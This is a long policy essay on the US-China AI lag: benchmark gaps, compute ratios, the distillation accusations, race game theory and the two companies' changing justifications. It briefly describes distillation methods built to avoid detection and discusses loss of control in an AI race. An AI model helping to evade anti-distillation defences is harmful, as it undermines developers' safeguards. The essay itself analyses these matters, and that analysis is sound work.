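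Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is much less informative. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's annual AI report. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent.

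According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7 percent of the lower score, but that percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce it to 1.6 percent without changing any model. A 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Arena measures which answers people like, so models with similar scores may still differ greatly in their ability at research or hacking.

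The measured lag also depends on the index. In October El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, described Kimi K3 as practically equal to Anthropic's most advanced model. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis that heavily weights agents and short programming jobs, scaling01 found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's index the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months, or about six months when comparing the two countries' trends instead of single models.

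All these figures measure how long ago America had what China has now. The time China will need to match the best current American model is a better guide to how long America could pause, but estimating it requires a forecast. scaling01 expected Chinese labs to match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its April release, which is longer than any of the blogger's backward-looking figures for Kimi K3.

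| Who measured, and when | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking skills | about 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
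| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, two indexes | 1.2 to 1.6, or 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ChinaTalk, late 2026 | General ability | 6 to 7 months |

The British figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI trusted the simulated attacks less because it had fewer of them, and warned that it could not predict from these results whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview. CAISI (2026) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2's hacking skills in its own assessment that month.

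Most careful estimates for 2026 therefore put the American lead at four to eight months. They probably understate it a little because they date models by release. In its article on a slowdown, ChinaTalk suggested adding about two months, since Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

### How large the gap in chips is

The companies base their case for export controls on compute, where the evidence for an American advantage is strong. In *2028*, Anthropic cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans, which found that Huawei would make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would make the American lead larger. A year earlier, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch's Blablová and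 Rahman (2025) had found Chinese hardware closing the gap on several measures, though they did not expect China to overtake the West. Both findings can be true because a chip can improve quickly while its maker remains unable to produce enough of them.

Other estimates of the gap range from 5 to 1, in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, to 50 to 1, because researchers count different things. America makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. But Chinese companies also use American chips, which they buy legally, smuggle or rent in foreign data centres, and these chips will make up about two-thirds of their computing power by the end of 2027. In one case, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, trained a model on rented Nvidia chips, and planned to take it home. The Institute for Progress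 (IFP), a Washington think tank, included rented chips in its count and estimated that the leading American labs have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones.

IFP also asked how large a lead such an advantage should produce. Judging by how models have improved with compute in the past, it arrived at about 13 months, roughly twice the lag that researchers measure. The reasoning can be put as a rule of thumb:

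1. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months.
2. Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind, not 13, so Chinese labs have made up two doublings by some other means.
3. Two doublings are equal to having four times as many chips.

ChinaTalk's author thought Chinese labs gained slightly more than this by following American work, and estimated that without it they would be 13 to 14 months behind. By the same rule, if China also lost access to American chips, a 50-fold disadvantage in compute, or about 5.6 doublings, would put it about 18 months behind. Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, a lead of 12 to 24 months, is therefore plausible, but reaching even the bottom of that range would require ending nearly all the copying, and the upper half would probably require ending most of the smuggling and renting too. These figures are rough because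 nobody knows whether the past relation between compute and ability will hold.

### The distillation claims

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, as policy researcher Toner (2026) explained to a Senate committee in April. Developers openly use it among their own models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reserved the term "adversarial distillation" for extracting a model's abilities without permission on behalf of a foreign adversary.

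In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them and focused on having AI agents write software. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 151 million exchanges in three months.

These accusations changed Anthropic's account of Chinese progress. In January 2025 Amodei had explained DeepSeek's low costs as normal for the industry. When ChinaTalk asked about reports that DeepSeek had distilled an OpenAI model, he said he had not looked closely at the evidence and could not tell whether the reports were accurate. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs had come close to American ones only because of their talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. This time the evidence, including figures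 Anthropic had published, came before the new explanation.

Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's records, but others have reported similar findings. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models and had used third-party services to hide the source of their requests, as Just Security reported. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe distillation methods, including some designed to avoid detection. According to Heffernan, China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot, which also concerned restricted chips, "entirely unfounded", but it gave no evidence. Large-scale distillation very likely took place.

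How much distillation helped is much less certain. Epoch AI argued in its newsletter article *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the amount of data is not the obstacle. A developer can distill R1 with about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch guessed that distillation could reduce the compute a lab needs severalfold but probably not tenfold, consistent with IFP's fourfold estimate. It also noted that a model trained on another's answers still needs expensive training by trial and error. The defence website War on the Rocks likewise warned that it would be complicated to work out how much of China's progress comes from distillation alone.

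Since early 2025, Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by a few months. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argued that this regular lag fits a cycle of copying better than independent invention. But other causes would produce the same pattern. Chinese labs can read published research, and according to ChinaTalk they can buy training data for far less a few months after American labs have paid full price. Epoch thought a steady ratio of compute between the two countries might explain the lag. Chinese engineers have also invented efficient methods, such as DeepSeek's way of reducing the memory a model needs, though American labs can copy those too.

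Distillation is also a convenient explanation for Anthropic. It can attribute a large lag to export controls and a small one to cheating by Chinese labs, so neither result counts against the controls. But new defences may make the explanation easier to test. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these defences have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

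If distillation has halved America's lead and the defences hold, Chinese labs' lag should grow over the next year or so. Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that it might reach nine months. If it stays at six or seven, either Chinese labs have found ways around the defences or distillation explained less than Anthropic claimed. It may be hard to tell which. ChinaTalk noted that resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and that anyone using Claude to write software can still see every action it takes, even when its reasoning is hidden.

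If Anthropic is right, the American companies' models are one of the main reasons Chinese labs remain close behind. Each stronger model Anthropic releases gives those labs something better to learn from.

### Did the argument soften when the lag grew?

The lag seems to have grown in the second half of 2025. On Epoch's index, a reasoning model that Alibaba released on 25 July scored 145.3, a little over three months after OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reached that level. (Epoch's published minimum lag is four months, presumably because it matches models slightly differently.) In November Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI judged the most capable Chinese model at its release, scored almost the same as Alibaba's model. Meanwhile the best American score rose from 147.4 to 154.0. By this simple measure the lag had doubled to nearly seven months, although the margins of error are wide and some of the change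 may be noise.

Anthropic's argument did not soften. In December Chhabra was still asking the Senate for tighter restrictions on China.

The same thing happened in May 2026. CAISI published its estimate of an eight-month lag 13 days before Anthropic issued *2028*. Anthropic cited CAISI for how often R1 complied with malicious requests, but on the lag it said only that American systems were thought to be "at least several months ahead". It also said that the compute gap appeared to be widening, and presented this as an opportunity for America to break away. A company worried mainly about a close race might have said that some of the pressure had eased.

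Anthropic can reasonably argue that it was aiming for a lead of 12 to 24 months and that eight months fell short of that. Amodei had already given a similar figure in the ChinaTalk interview, where he said that America should aim for a two-year lead and that a larger one was not feasible. With that lead, he said, it might spend six months making its own systems safe. But he did not say whether he would use a quarter of a smaller lead in the same way, and in *2028* Anthropic did not promise to use any of it for that purpose.

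Over the summer, however, AISI and Bloomberg Intelligence both found that the gap had narrowed, and Kimi K3 led some people to think it had closed. Yet in September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, because of the attack on Hugging Face and the speed of AI research. This suggests he had not been using China simply as a reason to go fast. He still treated China as a limit on the slowdown, but he now gave other dangers more weight.

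By the end of November, when estimates put China's lag at six to seven months and Ahmed was writing about nine, Amodei was telling readers that America's lead left room for reasonable precautions. In this case, the argument did soften as the lag grew. Anthropic's six-week delay is also close to a quarter of a six- or seven-month lead, the share Amodei had suggested in 2025, though that may be a coincidence.

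OpenAI's argument changed more and with less explanation. In March 2025, Lehane described America's lead as narrow and shrinking. Two months later Recorded Future (2025), a security company, estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind. By November 2026 typical estimates were six months or slightly more, and Altman and Brockman left China out of their statement on slowing down. They did not cite the larger lead as a reason, and although it might justify slightly less urgency, it cannot explain why China disappeared from the argument.

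## Does a lead for democracies justify building frontier AI?

In late 2026 American models were about half a year ahead of Chinese ones. Even if that lead is worth protecting, it does not follow that a company worried about AI should be building it. Neither Altman nor Amodei has set out every step in between, but the democratic-lead argument needs at least these premises:

1. Strong AI decides which countries have power.
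2. An authoritarian state could take the lead, and that would be very bad.
3. A lead for democracies is safer.
4. This company's work adds to that lead.
5. The added speed costs less than the lead is worth.

Premises 1 to 3 show only that somebody in a democracy should build frontier AI. To justify building it themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic also need premises 4 and 5, which they have discussed much less when they talk about China.

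### From better models to national power

Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay that a Chinese lead would leave China "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard quoted the passage and disputed premise 1, arguing that drones require minerals, factories, engineers and military units, which a country does not gain by having a model with a better benchmark score. He wanted anyone who warned of a Chinese lead to say which ability it concerned, how large it was, and whether it would last beyond the next model release.

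He also described a lead that would matter, in which China could hack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems could not detect the attacks or recover from them. This example supports Amodei's argument more than the drones do, because hacking skill comes almost directly from the model. Bauschard objects to the general claim that whoever leads in AI dominates, which does not rule out a narrower case for keeping up in particular fields.

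Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argued against measuring America's lead in months. By his estimate, one of several, America has about nine times as much AI compute as China. With equally good models, it could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces, so it could lose some of its lead in model quality without losing much power. An exception would be a hacking technique that only the better model can find, since more copies of a weaker model may not make up for it.

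### Is China trying to win?

Few critics deny that an authoritarian lead would be bad. More doubt the other half of premise 2, that China is racing for one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2026 book chapter. In April 2026 he and three co-authors published a paper on technology companies and their leaders as "power brokers" in the race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cited that paper in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) when they wrote that a race narrative had taken hold in the United States. They thought China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that America should avoid provoking it to start.

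Others dispute that the US and China are racing towards the same goal. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) contrasted American AI, which private investment pushes towards bigger models, with Chinese AI, which is driven by state planning and strongest in physical uses. Alvin Wang Graylin, the guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, called the belief that China would carry on and win if America slowed down "complete BS".

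These objections weaken the claim that China is racing, but premise 2 can be true even if China isn't. A country that wants AI mainly for its factories could still end up with the strongest models if everyone ahead of it stopped. Countries' aims also change, partly in response to what their rivals do.

There are signs of such a response among Chinese researchers. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, described a blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek and expects AI to program as well as he does within a year. He keeps building it because other companies would do so anyway, and wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wants DeepSeek to offer frontier AI openly and cheaply so that Anthropic cannot control it. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang called the comparison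 abhorrent, but found overwhelming support for the post in China's online technology communities.

Liu's reasoning closely resembles Anthropic's. Liu and Anthropic both fear the technology but build it because they believe it is coming anyway and the wrong people might control it. One researcher's views don't show what Beijing would do, but they suggest that the argument for a democratic lead can create some of the rivalry it assumes.

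### Could a race make democracies less safe?

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, took a different approach. They accepted for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understood this and wanted above all to survive. They then argued that these assumptions, the very ones that make a race seem necessary, also make it extremely dangerous. This is an attack on premises 3 and 5, and it has three parts:

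- **War.** If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have reason to steal its results or attack it before it finished. Good security would make theft harder and so make an attack more tempting.
- **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, since otherwise rivals could keep up. Very fast improvement also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it.
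- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled a system strong enough to defeat other countries could also overpower the rest of their own.

Katzke and Futerman saw only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war. China could fail to notice the importance of superintelligence, America could keep its project secret, or China could believe it had a good chance of winning. The last would require a race so close that it left no time for safety. This is a serious problem for Amodei's idea of a buffer, because a lead large enough to allow careful work might also frighten China into acting.

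The danger of war is the most speculative part. Rendall and colleagues oppose a race, but they gave reasons to doubt that it would lead to war: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily risky. They still worried that a race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, into a war.

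Amodei's best reply is that he wants a lead of a year or two rather than a sprint, with some of that time used for safety, and legal limits on how democracies use AI against their own citizens. This partly answers the objections about control and power. But it does nothing to reassure China, which would have to trust that a country seeking "robust military superiority" meant it no harm.

Amodei also argued that Chinese projects would run safety risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". This partly answers Bauschard, who accused him of treating AI as hard to control in general but obedient when he discussed China. But the argument fits poorly with the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own incidents, both of which he discussed in the same essay.

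### When holding back makes sense

Katzke and Futerman used an example to explain why a government might race despite these dangers. Suppose America believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. America expects a Chinese superintelligence to lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, and considers both equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build, accepting a 10 percent risk to everyone.

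The choice reverses if America comes to believe that the chance of China building one is below 10 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore described the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. With their illustrative numbers, one country's results are:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
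| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is more than 1/9. But this threshold depends heavily on how good it is to win alone. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, p would need to be at least 1/2. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

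The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argued that American officials make an agreement harder to reach when they insist that nothing matters except who wins. It drew on a model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026). The model depends on the gap between two rivals, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one outcome, which the columnist thought Amodei was planning for, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. In the model, this outcome ends when the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. On that reasoning, sharing evidence about accidents with Beijing would do more to end it than export controls.

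Amodei could reply that chip controls make pausing safer for the leading country even if the other country never stops. That is reasonable, but he would still be relying on a lead that he also wants to use up.

The disagreement about cooperation is largely about verification. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. A columnist in The New Indian Express was more doubtful, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. By 2026 commercial models were already helping to build their successors, which makes the columnist's view more convincing. Inspectors inside the labs might be able to tell the difference, but each country would have to let them in.

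### What one company adds

Even if the United States should lead, it matters whether Anthropic or OpenAI lengthens that lead, because other American companies would build frontier models without them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sihao Huang doubted that the average DeepMind engineer woke up thinking about beating Chinese companies. He thought DeepMind's biggest competition was probably Anthropic and OpenAI.

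Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has the best model, another American company is two months behind, and the best Chinese lab is seven months behind Anthropic. If Anthropic had never existed and Chinese progress were unchanged, the American lead would be five months. But if Chinese labs advance mainly by following the leader, they would also be about two months further back, and the lead would still be about seven months. On these assumptions, Anthropic adds between zero and two months to the American lead. It adds less if its engineers and chips would otherwise have gone to another American lab.

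A defender could answer that each lab contributes more than its own models because it pushes its rivals to work faster. This is probably true, but Anthropic initially worried that it might speed up the field in this way. A company that claims this effect as a benefit under premise 4 must therefore admit that it is a drawback under premise 5.

A defender could also point out that if every American company thought its own work unnecessary, none of them would build frontier AI. That would be a good reason for a company to start building if the others were about to stop, but in 2026 they were not.

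A better answer is that it matters which company leads. A careful company might protect its models better, refuse dangerous customers and persuade others to do the same. Anthropic has some evidence for this, including its refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies. But this is the race-to-the-top argument, and it would apply even if China had no AI industry. Competition with China makes a careful American leader more valuable only if its care also protects the lead over China, for example by preventing theft.

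The democratic-lead argument also supports building a strong model better than it supports selling it widely. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argued that American military systems depend on frontier models and that rivals can copy the abilities of any publicly released model. He wanted the Pentagon to have exclusive access to breakthrough abilities for a period before their public release. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first. But a company that needs revenue cannot keep its best models off the market for long.

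### Two ways to slow down

In December 2026 ChinaTalk examined what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. It compared Chinese labs to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, who blocks the wind. It used "drafting" to mean distillation and every other way of gaining from American work, including theft. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* described a similar comparison, to a water-skier behind a speedboat who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

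One way for American companies to slow down would be to keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. In the author's example, Chinese labs gain about six months by learning from American models, and American companies add a six-month delay. Chinese labs then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two may hardly change.

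The effect over time is easier to see with numbers. Suppose, in line with ChinaTalk's estimates, that Chinese labs are 6.5 months behind the models on sale, that American companies already keep their best models private for two months, and that Chinese labs would be 13.5 months behind without drafting. Suppose also that Chinese labs keep improving at their usual rate as long as they have a more advanced model to copy.

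| Months by which America leads | Before the delay | Six months in | Once the longer delay is routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on sale | 6.5 | 0.5 | about 5.5 |
| Best models inside the labs | 8.5 | 8.5 | up to 13.5 |

During the first six months American companies release nothing new, so Chinese models nearly catch up with what customers can buy. The lead inside the labs does not shrink, and it grows later as Chinese labs run out of newer models to copy. It would grow less if Chinese labs relied more on stolen secrets and research papers than on released models. Even so, delaying a release probably reduces America's real lead only a little, as ChinaTalk concluded, and releasing a model sooner probably adds little to it.

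The other way to slow down is to limit how much compute companies may use for research, or how far they may use AI to automate it. By a rule of thumb from the Institute for Progress, each halving of the American advantage in compute takes about 3.25 months off the lead that America would have without copying. If American companies gave up half their compute, that lead would fall from 13 months to 9.75. The measured lead, which reflects copying, would fall from 6.5 months to just under five if copying cuts any lead in half, as the institute's estimate implies, or to 3.25 if copying takes off a fixed 6.5 months. Either way, America would lose a good part of its lead but stay ahead, as ChinaTalk also expected. Cutting compute to a quarter could remove the whole lead if copying takes off a fixed 6.5 months.

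Parrack reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thought a leading American lab had about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart but did research only about 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of experiments does not double the rate of discovery. The American lab could therefore give up half its compute and still work about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese rival. He also argued that an unhurried company might lose little time overall, since OpenAI's failures in 2026 had forced it to pause for weeks or months.

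These estimates count against Amodei's warning that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead. Chinese labs that rely on American models can get close to those models more easily than they can surpass them. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, and a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that it would be hard to surpass Claude by copying it.

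The estimates also show a conflict between two of Anthropic's policies. The better its defences against distillation work, the less Chinese progress will depend on American progress. Hindustan Times suggested that American labs might regret cutting off their rivals, because the rivals would then have to develop their own methods. A slowdown would then start from a larger lead, but that lead would shrink faster.

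### How large a lead would be enough?

Premise 5 compares the downsides of speed with the value of a lead, so it requires some idea of how much lead is enough. Qian could not get a clear figure in Washington. She thought no lead would feel large enough there, because people judge it by more than model quality. They combine several supposed Chinese advantages into what she calls the "but China" bundle, which includes talent, electricity, data, sales, the spread of open models and everyday use of AI.

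She thought most of this mattered little to a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two-thirds of the electricity China consumes, and more power cannot replace the chips it lacks. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's large store of surveillance data isn't much help either, because labs increasingly improve their models with specialised training that needs a different kind of data. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic's Chhabra both told Washington that China's power supply threatened America's lead, and her point about electricity also weakens that argument.

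When David Sacks was Trump's AI adviser, he put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. His conclusion shows how hard it is to satisfy worry about losing the lead, since a lead of that size could equally support a pause of a month or two. Delaying a release could also make the worry worse, because the gap between products on sale would nearly close for a short time even though the gap in capability stayed the same.

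Qian's claim is less true of Amodei than of Washington, because he has at least named a target of a two-year lead, with six months of it spent on safety. But he also wanted the lead to be "as large as possible", a phrase Qian quoted as an example of the thinking she criticised. Someone who always wants a larger lead will always have a reason to go faster. A company could avoid this by promising in advance to spend a fixed share of its lead, perhaps a quarter, on safety, with independent evaluators measuring the lead. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made such a promise.

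## What the companies gained or lost with each change of reason

Without a promise about how much of its lead to spend on safety, either company could have picked its reasons to suit its business. One check is to compare its statement with what a company interested only in profit would have said on the same date. That company would have given whichever respectable reason helped it raise money, win customers or weaken competitors, and kept quiet about the rest. A match doesn't prove insincerity, but if the real statement differs and the difference cost money, the company probably meant at least part of it.

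### Money near every date

| Date | Change or statement | Money at about the same time | What profit alone would have recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei warns the Senate about adversaries | Amazon promises Anthropic up to $4 billion in September | The warning, without the strict standards he asked for |
| March 2024 | Anthropic claims to lead the field | Amazon completes that investment | The same claim |
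| July to October 2024 | Altman and Amodei publish plans for a democratic lead | OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in October; Amazon adds $4 billion for Anthropic in November | Much the same plans |
| March 2025 | Both send Washington their requests | Anthropic raises $3.5 billion; OpenAI announces a round of up to $40 billion | Most of the requests |
| September 2025 | Anthropic bars Chinese-owned customers and backs a Californian safety law | Anthropic raises $13 billion | Keep the customers and oppose the law |
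| October 2025 | OpenAI completes its new corporate form | Up to half of the $40 billion depends on it | The reason OpenAI gave, a need for capital |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops promising to pause alone | Anthropic raises $30 billion | Drop the promise |
| June 2026 | Amodei asks for binding tests | Anthropic files confidentially to list its shares | Nothing alarming before the listing |
| September 2026 | Amodei asks everyone to slow down | Anthropic shows its prospectus to investors | The same, if it was behind its rivals |
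| November 2026 | Amodei outlines a law; Altman and Brockman propose limits | Anthropic has just listed; OpenAI is seeking investors | Promise investors speed |

Some of these dates look damning. Anthropic sent the White House its proposals three days after its March 2025 funding round, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) lists at a valuation of $61.5 billion. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic released the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy in the same month as its $30 billion round, which valued the company at $380 billion.

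But Anthropic had at least five large financings between March 2025 and November 2026, counting the listing. At least ten of the 23 months from February 2025 to December 2026 therefore fall within a month of one, so a change of reasons on a random date would have had more than a 40 percent chance of looking suspicious. Dates are more useful for ruling explanations out, since a company cannot have changed its reasons to win a deal that nobody had yet thought of.

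The timing of Anthropic's 2026 warning about AI can be read in two ways. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, in the first half of the year Anthropic gave up its binding promise, raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public, and only then warned that AI might be getting too dangerous to keep building. Anthropic (2026) submitted its confidential draft on 1 June, and Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) placed the warning days later, when the company was worth $965 billion. Tech Trenches' reading is that Anthropic spoke up once the money was safe. But the public offering was still to come, and few companies choose that moment to alarm buyers. On either reading, the warning committed Anthropic to little, because it favoured a slowdown only if developers elsewhere agreed and somebody could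 enforce it. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that such a pause would need both the United States and China.

### The military case and the contracts

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy, six months before Altman wrote that there was no third option besides democratic and authoritarian AI. That December it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 the Defense Department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir less than a month after Amodei's essay on military superiority. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google and xAI each a contract with the same $200 million limit.

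Anthropic was presumably already talking to Palantir when Amodei published, so his argument suited the deal. A company interested only in profit would have made the same case to prepare its staff and customers. But the whole contract was worth at most 4 percent of a year's sales, since Anthropic reported revenue running at more than $5 billion a year by August 2025. Good standing in Washington was worth more, because both companies wanted federal help with power supply, permits and chip policy.

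Anthropic lost much of that standing in February 2026, when it refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the refusal had cost it revenue. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also warned them that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours, and Altman said it kept the same two limits. Critics doubted that the agreement's wording was as strong. A company that cared only about profit would have done what OpenAI did, accepting the best wording on offer and taking over a competitor's customer.

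### What Anthropic turned down

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its deals for $500 billion of compute, a team designing its own chips, and the end of its promise to pause. Amodei replied with his own list of choices that had helped safety and cost money, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints. They included strong filters against helping anyone make biological weapons, the delay of Claude Mythos, support for export controls, and the refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies. Amodei conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. He called the compute deals and the chip team ordinary business. Mowshowitz agreed that the choices had been expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

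The customer ban has the clearest cost. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that meant $300 million, it was about 6 percent of the company's yearly revenue at the time of the ban. Anthropic could afford the loss because it had announced $13 billion in new funding three days before the ban. Keeping those customers also carried a risk, since some might have used Claude to train competing models. Still, a company interested only in profit would have kept them, at least until the government made every lab refuse them.

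Support for export controls is weaker evidence, because the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint of a Global Times article, attributed Amodei's position to commercial interests two days after his September essay. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, made a similar charge from the American right, where Anthropic's critics usually want more competition with China.

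But Nvidia, on which Anthropic depends, dislikes the controls. Nvidia bought shares in the private sale that accompanied the listing, along with Google, Microsoft and several chipmakers, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, according to figures that thezvi quoted. Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei backed three bills to tighten export rules. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips abroad, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported. He risked annoying a supplier and shareholder, but the risk was small because Nvidia needs customers of Anthropic's size and can sell American buyers the chips it cannot sell to China.

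Rules against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would help Anthropic more directly, since it sells access to closed ones. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model, outranked most American products. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that supporters of open models then accused Anthropic of pushing the Trump administration towards a stricter policy. *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amodei denied having lobbied for a ban. A company thinking only of profit might have wanted a ban and still denied it. Anthropic also gave up little by denying it, because the administration was already threatening sanctions on Chinese labs over distillation, which would hit many of the same competitors.

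According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that distillation could make Claude less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper products. It also warns that the copies might lack Claude's safety controls and threaten national security. In Washington, Anthropic puts the safety and national security concerns first. Both accounts can be true, but an anti-distillation rule would not show which concern motivated the company.

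### State laws and campaign money

Anthropic's support for regulation has varied from law to law. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that replaced the vetoed SB 1047 and requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Amodei later said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version at a time when backing AI rules was politically dangerous. OpenAI had written to the governor that August, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they followed certain federal or European arrangements instead.

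SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law fits poorly with the usual suspicion that established companies want rules in order to burden newcomers. But Anthropic had to change little to comply, because it already published most of what the law required. Its losses were mainly political, including an accusation of "fear-mongering" from the White House a few weeks later.

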